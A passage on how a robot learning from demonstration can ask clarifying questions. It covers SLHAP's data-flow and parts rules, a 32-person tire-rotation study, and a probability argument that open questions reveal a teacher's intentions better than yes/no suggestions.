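A learner that can't decide between 0.77 and 0.29 could ask the demonstrator. CLIPS doesn't do this yet, and its designers leave clarifying questions to future work. SLHAP, the system that learned to change wheels from a person who named each small step, does ask. It uses two rules to decide when:

- **Data flow.** If one step produces or moves an object, the next step uses it, and the object stays in the hand in between, the robot suggests grouping the two. After "pick up nut" and "screw nut", it asks, "Should I group pick up nut and screw nut into a new task?"
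- **Parts.** If an object has several parts of the same kind and the teacher has just done something to one of them, the robot asks whether she will do the same to the others.

If the teacher agrees to a grouping, she also names the new step. In the mug recording, the data-flow rule would suggest combining the pickup and the wiping into one step, because the mug stays in her hand.

Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues tested the questions with 32 people who taught a simulated robot to rotate a car's four tires. All received descriptions of the eight small steps but no instructions for the whole task. The robot made suggestions to 17 of them and none to the other 15. Those who received suggestions gave significantly fewer commands and taught a hierarchy with significantly more groups. Among those 17, people who accepted more suggestions also gave fewer commands and taught more groups. The paper doesn't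 report the averages, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The researchers measured quality by the number of groups, counting only hierarchies that put the tires in the right places. Groups are useful because the robot can reuse them. But every accepted suggestion creates one, so the score rises when people say yes, whatever they had in mind before. "Should I group these?" is also a question about what the robot should do, so a teacher might agree because one command will then replace two, even if she had never thought of the two steps as a unit.

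Accepting a suggestion is therefore weak evidence of a prior intention. Suppose the robot asks the woman, "Was wiping the mug one of your steps?" She says yes with probability 0.95 if it was, and perhaps 0.6 if it wasn't, because the suggestion sounds reasonable. A yes raises the probability that wiping was a step only from 0.77 to 0.84, while a no lowers it to 0.29. An open question works better. If the robot asks how she would divide the task, she might list wiping separately with probability 0.7 if it was a step and 0.1 if it wasn't. If she listed it, the probability would rise to 0.96. If she left it out, the probability would fall to 0.52, close to its starting value.

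CLIPS doesn't use the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the person needs no help. A robot that suggests groupings when it asks questions should similarly record which ones it suggested, so that it doesn't later mistake them for the person's own.

The parts rule has an advantage over the grouping question, because the robot asks the teacher what she is about to do and can then watch whether she does it. Suppose the woman says she'll wipe the other mugs too, then puts a dry one straight into the drawer. Her answer and her behaviour disagree again, but this time the robot can see a possible reason. The mug was dry, and she may have meant only the wet ones.
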